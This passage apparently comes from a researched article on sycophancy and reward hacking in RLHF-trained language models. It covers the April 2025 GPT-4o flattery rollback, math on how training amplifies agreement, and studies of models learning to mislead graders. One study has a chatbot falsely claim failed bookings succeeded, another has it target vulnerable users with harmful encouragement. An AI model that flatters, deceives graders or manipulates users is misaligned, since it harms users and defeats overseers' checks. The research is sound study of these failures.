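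The substitution may also make the proxies look better than they are. The gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, and models this similar may make similar mistakes. A mistake that both make doesn't show up as a gap between their scores. The gold model's judgements were also consistent, while a person's can vary from day to day. All the fitted results came from one set of prompts, although a second set gave curves that looked much the same.

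In one of the paper's samples, the gold model, which the experiment used as its measure of true quality, scored a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55.

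## ChatGPT and the thumbs-up signal, April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to Ynetnews' *'We messed up'*, one user said they had stopped taking medication in favour of a spiritual journey, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm so proud of you and I respect your journey." Another joked about saving a toaster from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT told them they had made "a clear choice".

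The approval in this case came from real users, rather than from a model used in place of human raters, as in the 2022 experiment. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

### What OpenAI changed

ChatGPT's users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

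Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs data had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither reports an experiment retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

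### The tests before release

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article for which the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail on the release. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then A/B tested these on some of its users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

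By then the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches it because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People may also come back for praise as well as usefulness.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same approval that training had just rewarded. Garrabrant advised checking one proxy against another whose errors are independent, and here the errors largely coincided. The offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good too. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

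The remaining test was the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The company had good test results and a few people's doubts, and it launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

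The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints were evident. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that a "New Coke phenomenon" explained why the public disliked a version that test users had preferred. Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985 after the new one won taste tests, and met a public outcry. People can prefer a sweeter drink when they take a sip but not when they drink a whole can, and flattery may work the same way. But most people may have gone on liking HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, and neither they nor OpenAI give figures for everyone else.

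The rollback restored a model that still flattered users. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If HH was the first version to receive a reward from thumbs data, as OpenAI's description suggests, then GG's flattery came from something else in its training. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't have caused most of these crises, and a list of cases doesn't show how many ChatGPT caused.

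### When training makes a behaviour more common

According to OpenAI, one signal held sycophancy down until the others outweighed it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which this happens.

They start from the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Write $t=1/\beta$ for the tilt strength, so that a larger $t$ means harder optimisation. Let $g$ be any measure of a behaviour, such as 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The average of $g$ after training is then

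$$\mathbb{E}_t[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0\big[g\,e^{tr}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{tr}\big]}$$

where the subscript 0 marks averages over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting average from both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g]-\mathbb{E}_0[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\,e^{tr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{tr}\big]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour grows exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward across the starting model's answers.

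When each answer either endorses the false belief or doesn't, the result is easiest to read as odds. Let $p_0$ be the starting model's rate of endorsement and $p_t$ the rate after training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{tr}$ among the endorsing and the correcting answers. Then

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If a model endorses false beliefs 40% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, then with a tilt strength of 2 the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{2\times0.5}=e$, or about 2.72. The odds of endorsement rise from 0.67 to 1.81, and the rate rises from 40% to about 64%. In a model that starts at 1%, the odds are multiplied by the same factor, but the rate rises only to about 2.7%.

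A model that has learned the answer and almost never endorses the error therefore becomes only slightly more likely to endorse it, because training has few endorsing answers to promote. But training still multiplies the odds of endorsement, so with the same gap of 0.5, a tilt strength of about 9.2 would raise the 1% model's endorsement rate to 50%.

The formula also shows how changes that each pass a test individually can fail it in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's old mix of rewards scored endorsing answers 0.2 below correcting ones, that each of three changes raised the score for endorsing answers by 0.1, and that the tilt strength was 5. The old mix would lower a model's endorsement rate from 40% to 20%. With any one of the changes, the rate would still fall, to 29%. With all three, endorsing answers would score 0.1 above correcting ones, and the rate would rise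 to 52%.

As with the proxy that had a rare fault, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, while endorsing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. Correcting answers then score much higher on average. At a tilt strength of 0.5, training lowers endorsement from 40% to 31%. At a tilt strength of 2, it raises endorsement to 95%, because the rare answers that score 5 now get most of the weight. Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly, but it weights answers by a power of their rank instead of an exponential of their score.

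### Where the reward for agreement comes from

Optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement that is already in the reward. Even before the GPT-4o affair, researchers suspected that this preference came from human raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that five AI assistants shifted their answers towards the view the user expressed. They also found that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

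Shapira and colleagues connect such preferences to the reward. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one matter, and they are summarised by the average log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, the reward model favours endorsement on average whenever these average log-odds are positive. A fairly mild bias, with raters choosing the endorsing answer 62% of the time, is enough to produce the reward gap of 0.5 in the example above.

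A majority for agreement doesn't always make the average reward favour it, though. Suppose 60% of raters choose the endorsing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so good that 99% choose it. Endorsement still wins 54% of the votes overall. But its average log-odds is slightly negative, because the one lopsided comparison outweighs the nine close ones, so the average reward favours correction. This is mildly hopeful, because some very persuasive corrections in the data can offset a widespread taste for agreement, at least under gentle training.

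Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who state a false belief in a prompt usually hold it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. The conjecture is especially relevant to ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal, since the person clicking is nearly always the person who asked, whereas paid raters would disagree with some of the users whose conversations they judge.

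### A penalty for agreement, and the tests

The correction that follows from the theory subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The right amount is

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\ \frac1t\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

which in the worked example is exactly 0.5, the size of the unwanted advantage. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that endorse no more false beliefs than the starting model, this penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. The guarantee is modest, because a model that began at 40% stays at 40%.

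The penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement, and someone has to know which beliefs are false, because otherwise the model would be penalised for agreeing with people who are right. The detector is itself a proxy, and a model under training may learn forms of agreement that it misses, such as selective framing. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier lowered sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, but Shapira and colleagues' version has not been tested.

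To test the diagnosis, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, as a tentative suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or as a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

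The reward model scored the falsehood higher on many prompts, but it scored the correction higher on most. When the researchers applied best-of-n sampling, drawing more candidates increased sycophancy on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second, as the theory predicts. This test is less demanding than it may sound, because a reward model that scores endorsement higher will tend to select it, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. This can happen even when the correction scores higher on most prompts, because the increases in sycophancy on some prompts can be larger than the decreases on others.

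The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, and OpenAI had neither. It also does not show that the thumbs data covaried with flattery in April 2025, as the theory requires. Only OpenAI could check this, by scoring the older model's answers with the new reward.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Much of what people tell a chatbot concerns quarrels, plans and feelings. Flattery is harder to define on these subjects than on factual questions, where a researcher can look up the answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something the user had done or proposed to do. They then ran three preregistered experiments on how such endorsement affects people.

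The researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a signature. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be an average of percentage-point differences, so readers shouldn't take it as a ratio.

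The experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table gives the effect of supportive replies compared with critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

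| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Rated quality of reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

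People gave higher ratings to the reply that made them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who received support. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

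The last two columns matter most for the GPT-4o case because OpenAI's A/B test had measured ratings and return visits. In all three experiments, both measures favoured the sycophantic replies, so a company that used either one to choose between these two kinds of reply would choose the flattering one.

The effects on judgement were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use. In that experiment nobody established who had been at fault, so for some participants the supportive reply may have been correct. The studies also compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and part of that difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Shortly after the exchange, Cheng and colleagues recorded what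 participants intended to do, but not whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

Other evidence on harm is more reassuring. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices less polarised on average, even though the advice was measurably sycophantic. This can happen because a chatbot that leans towards a user's view can still be more moderate than the user.

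### Can researchers measure sycophancy without asking anyone?

Cheng and colleagues' experiments partly answer a complaint about earlier work. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers had measured sycophancy between 2022 and 2024, with methods that included giving the model a made-up description of the user, asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, and planting misleading words in a question. None of the studies measured whether people perceived the result as sycophantic, even though the word refers to flattery meant to win someone's favour.

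The complaint is reasonable when a test can't distinguish sycophancy from other explanations for a model's behaviour. A model that drops a correct answer when someone asks "Are you sure?" may be deferring to the user or may have been unsure. A model that adapts its answer to a user's profession may be giving sensible, personalised help. Batzner and colleagues recommend plainer terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests that involve no people. In a 2026 survey by Ye and colleagues, experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem but disagreed substantially on which behaviours count.

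But perception is a poor criterion, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called flattering replies objective, and effective flattery presumably goes unnoticed. If a model confirms a false belief that it would have corrected for a different user, the answer has changed for a bad reason, however anyone perceives it. Human judgements matter more for advice about quarrels, where no fact settles how much support is too much. The Reddit verdicts are human judgements, but of the person's conduct rather than the chatbot's reply.

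### Agreement as a way to avoid scrutiny

Sycophancy could also have causes other than rewards for agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), by the economists Xiaoyu Cheng and Pëllumb Reshidi, presents a model in which sycophancy arises even though nobody rewards agreement.

In the paper's model, a company advertises how well its AI does on, say, graduate mathematics. A user asks about something else, doesn't know how reliable the AI is there, and judges it by its answer. The company wants the AI to seem as reliable as advertised. An AI with weak evidence should rely heavily on what people already believe, so its honest answers stay close to what the user expects, while an AI with strong evidence can depart further from it. Users therefore take an unexpected answer as a sign of reliability, and a less reliable AI can seem more reliable by exaggerating its differences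 from what the user thinks rather than by agreeing with her.

Suppose a user expects to lose 2 kg on a diet, and the AI's honest estimate is 5 kg. In the paper's numerical example, an AI working from good evidence would give that evidence a weight of 97%, but this AI can justify only 30%. If the user never checks answers, the company does best by multiplying the gap between the AI's estimate and her expectation by about 1.8, so the AI reports 7.4 kg. If she checks a random quarter of all answers, the factor falls to 1.19 and the AI reports 5.6 kg. If she checks every answer, the AI still exaggerates slightly.

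The direction of the distortion can change when people check surprising answers more than expected ones. Each check may expose the AI's weakness, so the AI does better by giving answers that people are less likely to check. Cheng and Reshidi set the chance of a check at zero for an answer that matches the user's expectation, rising towards a quarter for very surprising ones. The AI's best policy is then to shift about 85% of its answers towards what the user believes and exaggerate the rest.

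If this is right, removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove the incentive to agree. More checking would help only to a limited extent, because uniform checking reduces flattery but increases exaggeration. But the paper contains no data. It assumes that the company sets its reporting policy to protect its reputation, and that users know the policy and update their beliefs correctly, which few ChatGPT users could do. It also defines sycophancy as an estimate that is too close to the user's view. This covers an answer about a diet that is shifted towards what the user believes, but not a chatbot that tells someone their business plan is brilliant.

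Cheng and Reshidi offer their theory to explain why sycophancy varies between topics. For example, models give in to a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. Shapira and colleagues' formula can also account for that difference, so it doesn't favour either theory. A model that almost never gets elementary mathematics wrong produces few answers that endorse a user's mistake, which leaves few for training to promote.

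The two explanations can also work together. Suppose raters check an answer only when it surprises them, and mark it down if they find a mistake. They then miss the mistakes that don't surprise them. An agreeable answer gets a better rating than a surprising one that is equally likely to be wrong, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour agreement even if no rater enjoyed being agreed with. Other researchers point to model size and instruction training, both of which increased sycophancy in 2023 experiments, or to models learning to manipulate the users whose feedback trains them.

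For the April update, the evidence favours the reward explanation. OpenAI changed the rewards and the flattery increased within a single release, while users' checking habits presumably stayed the same. The scrutiny explanation may be more useful for the milder tendency to agree with users that remains in models whose developers have tried to remove it.

### GPT-5 and OpenAI's current policy

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users complained to OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

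After complaining in April about too much flattery, users now complained about too little warmth. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT had declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". User approval was again a poor guide, since the model that did better in the psychiatrists' comparison disappointed users.

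Warmth and endorsement can be separated, at least in principle. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm tone had no detectable effect on how far people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, while endorsement had a large one. A company could therefore offer a friendly chatbot that still tells people when they are wrong, but people might not return to it as often.

Daily use is also a doubtful measure of benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but even then, frequent use would not show that the chatbot is helping them.

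After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. This addresses the mistake it made in April, when it trusted those results over its testers. In its first statement, the company had instead promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help only if it measures satisfaction by something other than return visits, because HH had done well on those.

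OpenAI introduced its current policy, the Model Spec of October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the honesty requirement as being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty.

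In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". According to the passage, a model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or to consequences they had overlooked. For example, it can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But it should not privately decide what the person "really" wants, and the choice stays with the user.

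Mowshowitz considers the new Spec close to the old one in substance, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The earlier Spec already contained a written rule discouraging sycophancy when OpenAI released HH. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them do so, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

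## Do models learn to mislead the people who grade them?

Raters may reward flattery because they enjoy it, but even a rater who wants only the truth can reward a wrong answer that looks right and would take too long to check. Training on such ratings could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with paid evaluators and reported that it happens. Other researchers often cite the result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive. A later re-examination of the code found faults that change what the experiment shows.

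### Convincing arguments and tangled programs

The experiment used two tasks. The first was answering questions from the QuALITY dataset, each about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The second was writing Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

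For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

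People then graded the model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dismissed applicants who simply agreed with the model.

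Training barely changed how often the model was right. The table shows how it affected the evaluators. A false pass is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False passes among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
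| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False passes rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. The error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers to each question. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the extra errors didn't come from less effort.

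The evaluators' comments suggest how the answers fooled them. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might contradict itself or cite irrelevant text. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them hard to read. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier model's version passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let the evaluator see that it missed a condition. The trained model's version passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests but all three tests the evaluator wrote.

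Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. Those models became more accurate, and false passes rose much less. This suggested that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR 2026 blog track) set out to extend the experiment and became suspicious of it. They reran the question-answering code with the general reward model and reproduced the reported pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that the original team had released chose B in 88.5% of cases.

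The code had cut every story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The Llama 2 model in the experiment could read at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but far less than this. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

The reward model scored each argument without seeing the story. It saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it couldn't tell whether the model in training had worked out the right answer. The model in training usually couldn't work it out, but training could still make its arguments sound better.

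Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. To do this they switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran another version with the new model and prompts but with the text still missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original pattern, although one passage in the re-examination says it does. Either the newer model or the new prompts also mattered, and the researchers lacked the computing budget to find out which.

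They repaired one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The model was right 72% of the time, but its wrong answers could have become harder to catch even as it became more accurate. Testing that would require new evaluators.

For the programming task, they inspected the code but did not retrain a model. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and had their endings cut off, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on this task.

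### The reply, and what survives

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. Real graders can't check a long article in a few minutes, and a reward model that can't see the story imitates that limitation. Many companies also shorten texts in training because long ones are too expensive to process. The team stands by the word "unintended" because nobody prompted the model to deceive or trained it on examples of deception, but accepts that others may define the word differently.

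The point about graders is reasonable, since many raters judge answers about documents they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would have the same problem. But the human evaluators in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, so withholding the passage from the reward model limited it more severely than the experiment limited them. Judges in the earlier study that supplied the human verdicts also lacked the full story, but they had other help, including a tool that checked quotations.

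Hiding most of the story from the model during training is harder to defend, because it has nothing to do with the limits of graders. A developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read the text. Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard pipeline and mentioned neither omission, so readers couldn't tell how unusual it was.

The human results still show that training a model can make careful, well-paid people more likely to accept its wrong answers. They don't show that ordinary RLHF does this, so the 24-point rise isn't a sound estimate of its effect. The programming result is more reliable because its main flaw, a reward for passing two easy tests, was deliberate and fully described. But it came from only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

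Accuracy on the questions improved in the control run, which rewarded true correctness, and this complicates the criticism a little. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could do better than chance when rewarded for right answers, so the uninformed reward model is more to blame than the missing text.

### How much a grader can check

A simple calculation shows why the repair could make such a difference. Suppose a grader checks a share $k$ of answers thoroughly and judges the others by appearance. If a share $c$ of all answers is correct, and a share $s$ of the unchecked ones looks right, the approval rate is

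$$A = k\,c + (1-k)\,s$$

If a grader checks everything, only accuracy affects approval. If the grader checks a fifth, ten more points of accuracy raise approval by two points, while ten more points of plausibility raise it by eight. If the grader checks nothing, accuracy has no effect. The reward model without access to the story was roughly in this last position.

Even a small $k$ can be enough if accuracy is easy to improve, because an answer can become more accurate and more plausible at the same time. With the full story available, the model could often find the right answer, and arguing for it was presumably easier than inventing evidence. The formula assumes that looking right is independent of being right, which is too pessimistic for most subjects. In the simple case it describes, the approval rate for correct answers exceeds the rate for wrong ones by exactly $k$, so a developer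 can estimate $k$ by mixing in answers already known to be right or wrong and comparing how often the grader approves each kind. The estimate needs repeating during training because the answers change and may become harder to check.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically analyses graders who see only part of what a model does. In its examples, an agent carries out tasks on a user's computer and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. If the evaluator tends to take a clean log for success, the agent gets more reward by hiding error messages. If the evaluator is too suspicious, the agent gets more reward by filling the log with detail that the evaluator would rather not read. A sceptical grader therefore isn't necessarily a remedy, because the agent may put effort into displaying its work instead of doing it well.

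A more direct test changes only what the grader can see. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned how the purchase had turned out. A larger language model played the shoppers and raters during training. Then 200 people tried the assistants. They looked for a product with a required feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the assistant about it because the listing didn't show it. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

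| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit to the buyer | Share who regretted buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit is zero for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, the benefit is higher the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would on average have done better to buy nothing, but at first they were just as satisfied as those who used the other assistant. Their immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with their benefit. The other group's ratings did correlate with benefit, so a rating can be informative about one model and nearly useless about another.

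The shopping assistants were given a table of the products' features or told that a feature was unspecified, whereas the model in the flawed question-answering experiment usually couldn't know the answer. Researchers can therefore test whether training made the assistants worse at knowing the facts or only at reporting them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined this in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on immediate satisfaction. The share of replies claiming that a product had a feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked it, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table gave no information.

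Liang and colleagues also gave the model the same facts as multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to each option. These probabilities changed much less than its claims to shoppers. The model therefore still had the information but no longer reported it reliably, which fits the word "mislead" better than the QuALITY result does. But the training feedback came from simulated raters and the models were small, so the size of the effect may be different in a commercial assistant.

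### Paid raters and ordinary users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strongly it affects models when paid annotators give the feedback. They consider feedback from users a different case. Carroll had already studied that case with Williams and other colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users, starting from a model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all situations.

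In one setting, a chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, it talks to simulated users about problems such as drug use. When all of them rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then changed the drug-use setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because its prompt described each user, portraying the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on such explicit descriptions.

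Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement gains one point from each of them but loses one from everybody else. A chatbot that treats everyone alike would lose 0.96 points on average by encouraging people, so the other 98% protect the vulnerable users. A chatbot that can recognise the vulnerable users would gain 0.02 points on average by encouraging only them, and no penalty in the reward offsets this small gain.

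Paid raters are harder to exploit than users, mainly because the model normally has no information about who will grade its answer. Only tricks that work on raters in general are rewarded. This protection is weaker if the raters chat with the model and reveal some of their views. A developer can also give paid raters instructions, reference material and more time. Users' one advantage is that they may eventually find out whether the advice worked, but they usually rate the answer before then.

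Safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference in the drug-use setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected no problem with the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, presumably because few test questions resemble a conversation with one of those users.

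The training used only simulated users, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but doesn't estimate how many there are.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful or biased answers. Larger models exploited those users less when acting as a therapist, but more when acting as a general assistant that gave advice or discussed politics.

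To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Once they called the chatbot a therapist, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. Larger models became clearly safer only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit warning and at noticing from a user's tone that they want approval.

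Safety training mattered too. In the therapy setting, two models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots, while similar-sized models with it showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues think their training method also helped limit exploitation. It compares five answers to the same prompt, so a harmful answer that the model almost never gives has little chance of being rewarded. The 2024 experiment picked the best and worst conversations out of 160, so its selection could include rare harmful ones. The newer study still relies on simulated users, and its largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the trends with size may not continue in larger models.

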